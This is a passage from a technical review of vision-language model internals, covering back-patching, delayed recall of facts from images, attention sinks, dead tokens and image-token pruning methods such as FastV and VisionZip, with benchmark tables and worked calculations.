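Nikankin and colleagues tested this idea with a method called back-patching. They saved the image tokens' hidden states from a later layer, or from a few adjacent later layers, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run on the same input. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between the image and text tasks.

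Without one result, a gain of 17.8 points for Pixtral on judging the mood of a scene, the average would be about 3.7. Nikankin and colleagues also tried many combinations of layers for each task and reported the best, apparently on the same questions, so the gains may be partly luck. But back-patching also raised accuracy on 3,000 VQAv2 questions by 3.2 to 4.6 points, and luck is less likely to explain gains that large on so many questions.

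Back-patching also gives image tokens extra processing, which could help regardless of timing. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions of the tasks, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. This control is imperfect because a model that already scores 99% on a text task has almost no room to improve. Repeating back-patching on the image tasks usually lowered accuracy, so more processing is not always better.

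### Recalling facts about what a picture shows

Timing could matter most for questions that need outside knowledge. To say which country a pictured glacier is in, a model must recognise the glacier and then recall where it is. Text-only models do much of this recall in the feed-forward networks of their early layers, at the tokens of the name. If a VLM recognises the glacier only in its middle layers, those early networks have already run.

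Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Too Late to Recall*. They compared 14 VLMs shown a picture of something with language models given its name as text. They used only questions for which the VLM had correctly identified the pictured thing. Eleven VLMs did worse than the language models, though four of them by no more than four points. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six models, including when the VLM first described the picture.

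| Model | Name as text | Picture | Picture, described first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 46 |

The LLaVA-1.5 comparison uses Llama 2 chat models, although LLaVA-1.5 builds on Vicuna. That mismatch can't explain the similar drop in LLaVA-MORE, which Venhoff and colleagues compare with Llama 3.1.

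They then estimated which layers mattered by adding noise to the name or the image tokens. In the language models, early layers at the name and later layers at the last position both mattered. In the LLaVA models, only the later layers at the last position did. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both the early and the later layers mattered, even with pictures. The LLaVA result makes it less likely that the early effect Basu and colleagues found in LLaVA was recall of facts about the picture, since Basu and colleagues had corrupted the question and not the image.

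Venhoff and colleagues got a matching result with classifiers trained on the hidden states of question tokens. The classifiers could identify the pictured object at every layer of Gemma and Qwen, but only from the middle-to-late layers of the LLaVA models. However, this delay may come from the transfer of information from image tokens to question tokens, rather than from the image tokens.

For a more direct test, they took the language model's early feed-forward outputs at the name's tokens and inserted them into the LLaVA models. This corrected 35% of the answers that the VLM had got wrong but the language model had got right, compared with 16% when they chose the position at random. The inserted outputs may already contain the recalled fact, so the result shows that LLaVA can use such information when it is supplied, but doesn't explain why it was missing.

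Back-patching corrected only 13%, and Nikankin and colleagues also found some of their smallest gains on factual questions. If the only problem were that image tokens became usable too late, moving them earlier should have helped more. The test in LLaVA-1.5-13B was weak, though, because it inserted the states at layers 13 to 23, well after the early layers. The models may also recognise the pictured thing mainly at text positions, which back-patching image tokens leaves unchanged.

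Describing the picture first puts the name into the sequence as ordinary words, which then pass through the early layers. This helped most of the models, as the timing explanation predicts. But it also helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which seemed to recognise objects early, by 15 points, so timing can't explain all of the benefit.

### Ready for the middle layers, or usable too late

The two explanations are partly compatible. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input best match text states from the middle layers. Such tokens may not need the early layers for a question about the colour of a shirt, which would explain why LLaVA-1.5 can learn to skip those layers. The same tokens are at a disadvantage for the question about the glacier. An image token can resemble the glacier's name at layer 8 without having passed through the earlier networks that recall facts about the glacier.

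This doesn't explain why back-patching helps with counting, which needs no stored facts. For counting, later layers do seem to make image tokens more useful. The difference from Fan and colleagues' results could come from the tasks or the models, because Fan and colleagues retrained only LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Nikankin and colleagues did not test.

Token length alone does not determine which explanation fits a model. Image tokens are about 66 times as long as text tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 37 times as long in LLaVA-1.5, yet only Qwen2.5-VL uses its early layers to recall facts from pictures. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5-VL's much longer multimodal training, on more than 4 trillion tokens.

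## Attention sinks and high-norm tokens among image tokens

A few image tokens have far larger norms than the rest, and a few draw much more attention than their content seems to justify. Researchers call both kinds attention sinks, but one kind arises in the image encoder and the other in the language model. Most models answer about equally well without the sinks that arise in the language model. Researchers still disagree about whether the sinks that arise in the image encoder carry useful information.

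### Why softmax attention produces sinks

An attention head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head responds to printed text, the picture contains none, and all 576 image tokens get a score of 0. Each token then has a weight of 1/576, so the head still adds the average of their values to the hidden state.

A sink prevents this. Suppose one more token always has a score of 10 and a value vector close to zero. It takes about 97% of the weight, so the head adds almost nothing. The head can still read a relevant token, because an image token with a score of 12 would get 88% of the weight.

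In text-only language models, the usual sink is the start-of-text token, which every later position can attend to. VLMs inherit this sink from their language model, and in many VLMs some image tokens become sinks too.

In most of Gemma-4's layers, each position can attend only to a window of recent positions, so a long image can put the text sink out of the question's reach. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, 2026) found that a few image tokens took 63% to 81% of the question's attention to the image in these layers. When they shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, a third to a half of the question's attention moved back to the text.

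### Sinks from the encoder and sinks from the language model

ViT sinks arise in the image encoder. Darcet and colleagues described them in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* and added spare tokens, called registers, to the encoder's input. The high norms moved from the patches to the registers, and the patch vectors became more useful for finding objects without labels. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B's image encoder, most patches had a norm below 60, while typically three to five per image had a norm above 100.

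LLM sinks arise in the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Zhang and colleagues defined a sink as an image token outside the object in question that receives at least 100 times the average attention per image token. These sinks received 2% of the attention to the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The shared encoder can't explain this difference, though the two models' training may also differ.

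### Identifying LLM sinks by their largest coordinates

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the same irrelevant patches whether the text token was "knife" or "cup". The hidden states at these patches had very large values in the same few coordinates as the hidden state at the start-of-text token.

They turned this into a test. For a hidden state $x$ with $D$ entries and a set $S$ of sink coordinates, they compute

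$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in S} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

and count the token as a sink if $\phi(x) \geq 20$. The coordinates depend on the language model. For LLaMA-2-7B, the base of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they are numbers 1415 and 2533.

Suppose the third coordinate of the short vector $x = (3, -1, 9, 3)$ is the only sink coordinate. The squares sum to 100, so the root mean square is $\sqrt{100/4} = 5$ and $\phi(x) = 9/5 = 1.8$. The maximum score for a vector with $D$ entries is $\sqrt{D}$, which is 2 here and 64 for LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096 entries. If all the other entries in a LLaMA-2-7B vector had a size of 1, the sink coordinate would have to be about 21 to reach the threshold, and it would account for almost 10% of the vector's squared length.

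Doubling every entry of $x$ leaves $\phi(x)$ unchanged, so a token can have a very large norm without being an LLM sink. A test based on norm can therefore pick out different tokens than a test based on these coordinates.

Kang and colleagues then stopped the text from attending to the sinks they had found, which were mostly in the background. Masking these sinks hardly changed performance, but masking the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably. The sinks also added much less to the text tokens' hidden states than other image tokens did, as measured by multiplying each image token's attention weight by the content it contributed.

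### Moving attention from sinks to other image tokens

If attention to sinks contributes so little, moving it to other tokens might improve a model's performance. Kang and colleagues tested this in two steps, without retraining the model.

1. They select heads that focus on the image. A head must give at least 20% of its attention to image tokens, and a large enough share of that must go to image tokens that are not sinks.
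2. In these heads, they take 60% of the attention from every sink, including text sinks, and divide it among the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the text sink, 0.2 to an image sink, and 0.2 and 0.1 to two patches of a shirt. The method takes 0.42 from the two sinks, which fall to 0.20 and 0.08, and gives it to the shirt patches, which rise to 0.48 and 0.24.

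The table shows scores before and after the change on four tests. VizWiz has questions from blind people about photographs they took, and MMVP has pairs of images that CLIP tends to confuse.

| Model | GQA | VizWiz | MM-Vet | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 53.7 | 31.1 → 33.7 | 3.3 → 9.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.5 → 64.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 63.2 → 63.5 | 52.1 → 55.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63.2 → 63.5 | 63.0 → 65.1 | 60.0 → 61.2 | 51.3 → 56.7 |

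Every score rose, though the two newer models gained little on GQA and MM-Vet. The threshold for selecting heads differed between groups of benchmarks (0.8 for general questions, 0.5 for hallucination and 0.9 for visual detail), which may have favoured the method slightly.

When Kang and colleagues moved the attention in all heads instead of only the selected ones, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce usable answers and scored 0 on every test they tried. This would be expected if attention on sinks keeps the output of many heads small, so that they add little irrelevant content.

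The gains may also come simply from increasing attention to the rest of the image, wherever that attention is taken from, so they don't show that sinks had been holding the models back. When Zhang and colleagues moved attention from image sinks to the rest of the image in newer models, attention to the relevant object rose by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy did not change. Both results may be right, because Zhang and colleagues did not also take attention from the text sink, and their questions were about small details in high-resolution photographs.

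### Removing the sinks

Fan and colleagues traced LLM sinks through LLaVA-1.5-7B. These tokens are already similar across images at the input, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but they begin to act as sinks only after layer 2. The second feed-forward network turns them to almost the same direction as the start-of-text token. When they skipped it at the sink positions, the tokens stayed less similar to the start-of-text token and drew much less attention. The average score over four groups of benchmarks was 52.8 with the network skipped, compared with 52.7 for the original model.

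Removing the sinks before they entered the language model made no difference either:

| Tokens removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.7 |
| LLM sinks | 52.7 |
| ViT sinks | 52.8 |
| Both | 52.8 |

Removing the LLM sinks shifted the attention they had received to text sinks in the system message. Other sinks evidently remain available, so this result doesn't show that the model could work without any.

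Zhang and colleagues found the same shift in newer models, with a method that leaves every token in place. They first looked for a property that identifies image sinks in all the models they studied. The length of the hidden state worked well in some families but poorly in others. The best indicator was the direction of the token's key. After subtracting the average image key, they compared each image token's key with that of the text sink:

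$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_{t} - \bar{k})}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k} \rVert\, \lVert k_{t} - \bar{k} \rVert}.$$

Here $k_j$ is the image token's key, $k_t$ is the text sink's key, and $\bar{k}$ is the average image key. This measure separated sinks from other image tokens with an AUC of at least 0.99 in all seven models that had strong sinks.

An experiment on 20 images suggests that this direction causes the attention. When eight random image tokens were given the text sink's key, they took 91% to 97% of the attention to the image. Tokens given random keys of the same length took at most 9%.

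They then adjusted the sinks' keys so that the keys no longer stood out in this direction, and left the values unchanged. The table shows results for the four models that have strong sinks and whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt. "Peak on object" is how often the most attended image token lay on the object in question.

| Model | Question's attention to text sink | Peak on object | Same answer as before |
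|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 0% → 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 0% → 41% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 0% → 72% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 0% → 16% | 97% |

Most answers stayed the same, but the attention maps changed substantially. Before the adjustment, the most attended image token never lay on the object, so it would have misled a researcher who used it to identify the part of the image the model relied on.

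This result does not hold for every model. In Gemma-4, the image sinks have values of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output in their layers, so their content reaches the text. The same adjustment changed 15% of Gemma-4-12B's answers. It changed 19% of the answers of Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak sinks, and lowered that model's accuracy from 68% to 61%. Small models may be easier to disturb, or the adjustment may have affected tokens that were not acting as sinks.

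Attention can also be misleading when no single token dominates. In *VisiPruner*, Fan and colleagues found that the most attended image tokens in the early layers were the same for "What color is the dog?" and "Is there any scooter?". InternVL2.5-8B, like LLaVA-1.5, did almost as well on GQA when the most attended 10% of image tokens were removed in the first two layers (63.2, compared with 63.6).

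### Dead tokens

Fan and colleagues found dead tokens in LLaVA-1.5, where they make up about 30% of the image tokens, but not in newer models. Unlike sinks, dead tokens draw little attention, together receiving less than 8% of the text's attention to the image in every layer. Their hidden states also hardly change through the language model.

Dead tokens form late in the image encoder. Around layer 21 of CLIP, their norms rise sharply and the tokens turn towards a common direction.

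The researchers removed all the dead tokens at the input and, for comparison, removed the same number of other image tokens at random.

| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many others | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

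The comparison between the last two rows is good evidence that the dead tokens matter less than the others. Almost all of the one-point improvement over the original model comes from locating objects, so it doesn't show that dead tokens disturb the model's vision in general. Even removing tokens at random lowered the score on general questions by only 1.5 points, so those questions are a weak test of how much any group of tokens matters.

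### Whether ViT sinks carry useful content

Three studies of LLaVA-1.5-7B suggest different answers.

| Study | How it selects tokens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Norm above 100 in the encoder | ViT sinks decode to the picture's main object and are enough for some questions |
| Fan and colleagues | Norm above 75 in the encoder's last layer | ViT sinks are nearly identical across images, and removing them costs nothing |
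| Huang and colleagues | The three tokens with the highest norm | These tokens are often the ones with the most gradient-weighted attention |

The last row comes from Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Nüwa*, a paper about reducing the number of image tokens.

The first disagreement is about how much attention the language model gives ViT sinks. Fan and colleagues write that it largely disregards them. Luo and colleagues found that a ViT sink received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 1.27% for an LLM sink and 0.15% for any other image token. These seem to be shares of the attention to the image, since 576 tokens at roughly these rates add up to about 100%. Four ViT sinks would then receive about 4.5% together. That is about seven times what they would receive if attention were spread evenly, but most of the attention still goes to other image tokens, so the two descriptions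 conflict less than they seem to.

Luo and colleagues also found that ViT sinks have their own large coordinates in the language model (982, 2494 and 3263). Kang and colleagues checked only coordinates 1415 and 2533, so their method probably treated most ViT sinks as ordinary image tokens and gave them extra attention. Some of the method's gains could therefore come from ViT sinks.

The second disagreement is about what information ViT sinks hold. Fan and colleagues averaged the ViT sinks in each of 1,000 images and found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the averages. They conclude that ViT sinks mostly hold the same redundant information whatever the image shows.

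A cosine of 0.99 still leaves room for information about the picture. Suppose that each image's average is a shared vector $m$ plus a part $d$ that depends on the picture, and that these parts are at right angles to $m$ and to one another. If all the $d$ have the same length, the cosine between two images is

$$\cos = \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \lVert d \rVert^2}.$$

This equals 0.99 when $d$ is a tenth as long as $m$. For a token with a norm of 100, the part that varies could have a length of about 10. Averaging several sinks also hides some of the differences between them. The matrix that produces an attention head's values could in principle discard $m$ and keep $d$.

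Luo and colleagues give direct evidence of such content. They blocked all attention to image tokens in the language model, passed the tokens through every layer and read them with the output vocabulary matrix. The ViT sinks often gave words related to "cat" in 300 pictures of cats and words related to "person" in 300 pictures of people. Other image tokens gave far fewer fitting words. Because attention was blocked, this information could not have come from other patches inside the language model. The different words for cats and people also show that the sinks are not the same in every picture.

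Their other evidence about what ViT sinks contain is weaker. They mapped which patches attend to a sink inside the encoder and found those patches spread over the foreground or background. From this they infer that the sink captures the wider scene, but the maps only show where the sink's content goes. Finding out where that content comes from would require mapping the patches that the sink itself attends to.

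The third disagreement is over whether the model uses this content. Luo and colleagues gave the model either only the ViT sinks or only the other image tokens, on 600 questions from five benchmarks. GPT-4o rated how complex each picture was and how much each question depended on the whole scene. The model did well on simple pictures with only the sinks, but it answered questions about local details in complex pictures better with only the other tokens.

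Fan and colleagues tested whether the model needs ViT sinks when it has all the other tokens, whereas the sinks-only test measures whether the sinks are enough by themselves. The sinks can be enough but unnecessary if the other tokens carry the same information, such as that the picture contains a cat. This is consistent with the object studies, where ablating high-norm tokens had almost no effect.

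The sinks-only result may also overstate what the sinks contribute. Some of the questions came from ScienceQA, where a model can do well with little of the image. When Huang and colleagues kept a random selection of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, averaging 64, accuracy on ScienceQA fell only from 69.5 to between 65.5 and 68.1. Comparing the sinks-only score with the score without an image would show how much of it depends on the sinks.

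Huang and colleagues provide further evidence that the model uses high-norm tokens. They compared the three highest-norm tokens with the three that had the highest attention after weighting by gradients, which estimate how much the answer depends on each connection. The overlap was 72% for questions about images and 66% for locating objects, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance among 576 tokens.

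This is stronger evidence than a high attention weight alone, because a sink with a value vector near zero should have a small gradient. But a token can affect the answer by adding the same vector for every image, so the overlap doesn't show that these tokens describe the image.

Their method also selects tokens partly by the length of their keys in the encoder, and leaves those with the longest keys unchanged when it merges others with their neighbours. GQA accuracy was 60.2 with this exemption and 57.9 without it. However, most of the other tokens were already gone, so each remaining token mattered more than in the tests by Fan and colleagues. Blending a high-norm token with its neighbours may also do more harm than removing it, because blending gives the model a vector unlike any it was trained on.

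The evidence therefore suggests that LLaVA-1.5's ViT sinks carry some information specific to the picture, but that the model has little need for it when the other tokens are present. Causal patching could test this more directly. A researcher could replace the ViT sinks in a picture of a dog with those from a picture of a cat and leave everything else unchanged. If the answer changed, that would show that the model uses the sinks to identify the animal even when the other tokens come from the dog picture.

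## How many image tokens can be removed, and what that shows

LLaVA-1.5 answers many questions about photographs almost as well after losing half or more of its image tokens, but a heavy loss can leave it unable to locate an object. Researchers developed token pruning, the removal of image tokens before or during the language model's computation, mainly to save time and memory. A model can lose a token without harm for several reasons, and good scores after pruning don't show which one applies, though researchers often take them as evidence that most image tokens are redundant.

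### Dropping half the tokens after layer 2

Researchers usually compare new pruning methods with FastV, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024). FastV was based on the finding that, from layer 3 of LLaVA-1.5-7B onward, 85% of the attention from the words of the answer went to the system message. In those layers, an average image token received 0.21% as much attention as an average system-message token, compared with 50% in the first two layers.

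Chen and colleagues suggested that the shallow layers gather the image's content into a few "anchor" tokens, which the deeper layers then use instead of the image tokens. Anchors in the system message can't hold image content, because the system message comes before the image and the causal mask stops it from taking in anything that comes later. The system message probably receives attention because it contains ordinary attention sinks.

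FastV needs no retraining, and it works whether or not this explanation holds. It runs the model normally up to layer $K$, ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive there, and drops the lowest $R$ per cent from all later layers. Chen and colleagues define the ranking score as the average attention a token receives from all other tokens, but *Feather the Throttle* (Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy, 2024) reports that in practice the score is the attention from the last text token.

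With $K = 2$ and $R = 50$, LLaVA-1.5-7B processes 576 image tokens for two layers and 288 for the other thirty. The remaining share of the work is

$$\frac{2 \times 576 + 30 \times 288}{32 \times 576} = \frac{9{,}792}{18{,}432} \approx 0.53.$$

This assumes that every token costs the same. Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of one layer with $n$ tokens as

$$4nd^2 + 2n^2d + 2ndm,$$

where $d$ is the width of the hidden state (4,096) and $m$ the inner width of the feed-forward network (11,008). Only the middle term, for comparing tokens with one another, grows with the square of $n$. At 576 tokens it makes up about 3% of the total, so the full formula gives 52%, close to the simple count. At LLaVA-NeXT's maximum of 2,880 tokens, it would make up 13%.

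The table shows FastV's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The caption tests are scored with CIDEr, A-OKVQA contains questions that need everyday knowledge, and MMMU contains expert-level questions from many disciplines.

| Image tokens dropped | Nocaps captions | Flickr30k captions | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 |
| 50% after layer 2 | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 |
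| 75% after layer 2 | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 |
| 90% after layer 2 | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 |
| 50% at random, before layer 1 | 100.9 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 34.3 |

Dropping half the tokens barely lowers the scores on any of these tests. Dropping 90% cuts the caption scores by more than a quarter but leaves the MMMU score unchanged, so LLaVA-1.5's MMMU score evidently depends little on the images.

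Selecting image tokens by FastV's "importance" ranking made only a small difference compared with selecting them at random. When Chen and colleagues dropped a random half of the image tokens after layer 2 of a retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, the Flickr30k score was 68.3, compared with 70.0 for FastV's selection. The other three scores differed by at most 0.6 points. Removing text tokens did much more harm. When they applied FastV to the question tokens instead, accuracy on A-OKVQA fell from 78.5 to 56.5.

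With half its image tokens removed, LLaVA-1.5-13B took 0.341 seconds per A-OKVQA question, about the same as the full 7B model, and scored 80.5 against the 7B model's 76.7. The paper's table lists this test under $K = 0$, the setting in which FastV drops tokens at random before the language model. On this benchmark, using a larger language model improved the score more than keeping the other half of the image tokens.

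### Where later methods cut

Huang and colleagues sort pruning methods by where they remove tokens. The table extends their scheme with methods that eventually remove every image token.

| Where tokens are removed | Examples | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Before the language model | VisionZip, PruMerge | The image encoder shows which tokens matter, whatever the question |
| After one early layer | FastV | Attention in that layer shows which tokens matter |
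| In several stages | PyramidDrop, SparseVLM, HiMAP | The model needs fewer tokens as it goes deeper |
| All of them, after a middle layer | VisiPruner | The text positions hold everything needed by then |

The point at which image tokens are removed affects how much time is saved. Huang and colleagues measured how long LLaVA-1.5-7B takes to process a prompt under different removal methods, each keeping an average of 64 image tokens. FastV reduced the estimated computation by 86%, but processing time fell only from 124 to 92 milliseconds. VisionZip, which removes tokens before the language model, reduced the time to 45 milliseconds.

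HiMAP, the method of Yin and colleagues, follows from their view that question tokens take in most of the visual information in the early layers. After layer 2, it keeps the half of the image tokens to which the question tokens attend most. After layer 8, it ranks the remaining tokens by attention among the image tokens and keeps a quarter of them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 576 tokens become 288 and then 72, which leaves

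$$\frac{2 \times 576 + 6 \times 288 + 24 \times 72}{32 \times 576} = 0.25$$

of the work. Scores hardly changed: VQAv2 went from 78.3 to 78.6, POPE from 86.4 to 86.2, and ScienceQA from 67.9 to 68.3. For captions and longer answers, Yin and colleagues moved the second cut to layer 15, which fits the finding that descriptions depend on the image for longer than short answers do.

They then tested the ranking rules. When they ranked image tokens by the attention received from other image tokens and made the cut at layer 2, ScienceQA accuracy fell to 62.4. They take this as evidence that information moves from the image to the question early. The causal mask could also explain the drop. The first image token can receive attention from the 575 image tokens after it and the last from none, so this rule may favour the top of the picture regardless of what the picture shows. At layer 8, the choice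 of rule changed accuracy by only about one point.

*VisiPruner* starts from the opposite assumption, that the shallow layers move no visual content into the text. Fan and colleagues designed it to work in three steps:

1. In the shallow layers, the text's attention to the image goes to a single image token in layer 1 and stops after that. Image tokens also stop attending to one another.
2. In the middle layers, the method estimates each image token's influence on the last position. It sets that token's attention weight to zero and compares the new attention output with the old one. At the first layer where removing a token lowers the cosine between the two below 0.995, it discards every token whose removal moves the output by less than 0.2.
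3. Once the surviving tokens have had no measurable influence for two consecutive layers, it removes them too.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an average of 10.3 image tokens remain after the second step, and the last ones are removed at layer 23.9 on average. GQA accuracy falls from 62.0 to 61.3 after the second step and to 61.0 after the third. The full method scores 60.3. Its total saving is only 54% because all 576 tokens still pass through the feed-forward networks of the earlier layers.

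The method chooses tokens by their effect on the attention output, which depends on their value vectors as well as their attention weights. Fan and colleagues compared this with keeping the ten tokens that the last position attended to most at layer 16. On GQA, their method scored 61.3 and the attention-based choice scored 60.3. On MM-Vet, where answers can be longer, the scores were 31.9 and 25.4.

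The losses are larger on some other models. With *VisiPruner*, InternVL2.5-8B fell from 63.6 to 58.8 on GQA and from 84.6 to 79.6 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of many visual skills. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 0.2 points on GQA but 2.5 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures.

HiMAP and VisiPruner are based on contradictory accounts of what the early layers do, yet both preserve most of LLaVA-1.5's accuracy. A pruning method's success is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind it. The knockout experiments test those theories more directly.

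### A compressed context for later questions

HiMAP and *VisiPruner* choose tokens after the model has received the question. Kaduri and colleagues tested whether InternVL2-76B could answer from tokens chosen before it received the question. They asked it to describe a picture and kept the text of that request together with the image tokens that received the most attention in each layer. The model then used only this "compressed context" to answer new questions about the same picture.

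They report that the compressed context is one-twentieth the size of the full one and reaches 96% of its performance. The table shows average accuracy on ten kinds of yes/no question from MME, a test of perception.

| What the model could use | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 1,695 | 84.8% |
| Text of the request and top 5% of image tokens | 201 | 81.5% |
| Text of the request and top 2% of image tokens | 151 | 77.2% |
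| Top 2% of image tokens only | 91 | 62.4% |
| Text of the request only | 60 | 61.0% |
| Its own written description, given to GPT-4 | 172 | 73.2% |

The 96% is the compressed context's score of 81.5 divided by the full model's 84.8. Guessing would score about 50% on yes/no questions, and the compressed context keeps about 90% of the full model's advantage over guessing. It also keeps 91% on a stricter measure, the share of pictures for which every answer is correct.

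The size of the reduction is less certain. Kaduri and colleagues report a factor of 20, 15 or 12 in different places, but the token counts in their table give a factor of about 8.

The request's text alone and the most attended image tokens alone both do little better than guessing, but together they reach 77%, even with only 2% of the image tokens. This may be because the two hold different information, or simply because the model works badly when either is missing.

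The effect of compression depends on the type of question. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.3% on positions and from 90.4% to 78.9% on landmarks, but rose from 67.5% to 77.5% on reading text. All the reading scores are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 questions. The rise would then be four more correct answers, so it probably doesn't mean that compression helps reading.

### Random choice as a baseline

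Pruning methods should beat random selection by a wide margin if they identify the tokens that matter. Wen and colleagues questioned in 2025 whether they do. Huang and colleagues then compared pruning methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, cutting the image tokens from 576 to an average of 64 and measuring how much of the original score remained across nine benchmarks. For each place where the methods remove tokens, they also tested removing tokens at random, and for two of these places they tested average pooling, which merges neighbouring tokens into one.

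| Where tokens are removed | Pruning methods | Random | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of the language model | FastV 78.3% | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| Several layers | PyramidDrop 72.0%, SparseVLM 90.2% | 82.5% | – |
| Before the language model | VisionZip 94.5%, PruMerge+ 91.7% | 82.4% | 77.2% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that advanced methods offer limited benefits over simple ones. This is true of FastV and PyramidDrop at this level of pruning, but SparseVLM keeps about 8 points more than random selection and VisionZip about 12 more, so some methods find tokens that are more useful than average.

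Each random choice of a ninth of the image tokens kept about 94% of the MMMU score but between 54% and 74% of the MM-Vet score. An average over many benchmarks therefore depends heavily on how many of them require looking closely at the image.

### A ranking that favours the bottom of the picture

Endo and colleagues found that FastV does little better than chance partly because it keeps mostly tokens from the lower part of the image. They trained a model on LLaVA's data, using Llama 2 7B and a different image encoder from LLaVA's. When FastV dropped 75% of the image tokens after layer 3, the tokens it kept were on average 80.7% of the way down the image. That average would be about 50% if position made no difference, and 87.5% if FastV kept only the bottom quarter.

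They trace the bias to rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes order by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. In language models with RoPE, attention between tokens tends to weaken with distance. The image tokens run from the top row to the bottom, so the bottom rows are closest to the text that follows and receive more attention, whatever they show. The bias was weaker at later layers, where the kept tokens also clustered around the object in the question.

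Despite this poor selection, most scores held up. The table gives the relative fall in performance after FastV dropped 75% of the tokens.

| Test | Fall |
|---|---|
| Spatial relations, yes/no (VSR) | 0.1% |
| Counting (TallyQA) | 3.7% |
| Presence of objects (POPE) | 4.8% |
| Questions about photographs (GQA) | 7.7% |
| Reading text (TextVQA) | 42.0% |
| Locating objects (RefCOCO) | 88.9% |

Endo and colleagues tested whether a model that has lost most of the upper picture can still answer well because the question tokens have already copied the missing content in the first three layers. They recorded which tokens FastV kept, then removed all the others before the language model in a second run, so the text never had access to them. Scores fell little or not at all on every test. Little of what the question tokens copied from the discarded tokens in the first three layers therefore affected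 the answers.

Endo and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks don't require detailed vision. When they removed the image entirely, most scores fell substantially. But a benchmark can require some visual information and still be solvable from the bottom of the picture, so a drop in score without the image isn't enough to show that the benchmark tests fine perception.

The control does not rule out that tokens at the bottom carry information about the scene above them, because the image encoder processes the whole picture before any token is removed. The ablations suggest that details of small objects spread only about one patch, but information about the general scene could spread further. Painting over the upper part of the photograph before encoding it would remove that information too. If scores still held up, the case against the benchmarks would be stronger.

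Endo and colleagues propose FEATHER, which ranks tokens without RoPE, also keeps some evenly spaced tokens, and prunes more heavily at a later layer. With a similar reduction in computation, it scored more than five times as high as FastV at locating objects. By the second half of the layers, it kept only 3.3% of the image tokens.

### Locating objects and reading text

A better ranking doesn't fully solve the problem with location. With 128 image tokens, VisionZip kept 97.6% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score on general benchmarks but almost none of its ability to draw a box around a described object. The table gives accuracy on one of the RefCOCO tests, where the full model scores 58.3. Nüwa is Huang and colleagues' own method.

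| Method | 128 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FastV | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| SparseVLM | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| VisionZip | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Average pooling | 23.0 | 12.0 |
| FastV with stretched positions | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| VisionZip with stretched positions | 21.4 | 11.6 |
| Nüwa | 45.1 | 29.4 |

Huang and colleagues blame the loss of a "global spatial reference frame". VisionZip assigns the surviving tokens a short run of consecutive positions, which no longer indicate where the tokens were in the image. FastV keeps the original positions but leaves gaps. To address this, Huang and colleagues stretched the surviving tokens' positions to span the full original range while preserving their relative distances.

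The repair helped VisionZip a good deal, which agrees with the shuffling experiments, where models needed the order of the tokens to locate an object. But it recovered only about 31% of VisionZip's loss at 128 tokens and 6% of FastV's. Lost positions therefore can't be the main cause by themselves, although Huang and colleagues describe them that way.

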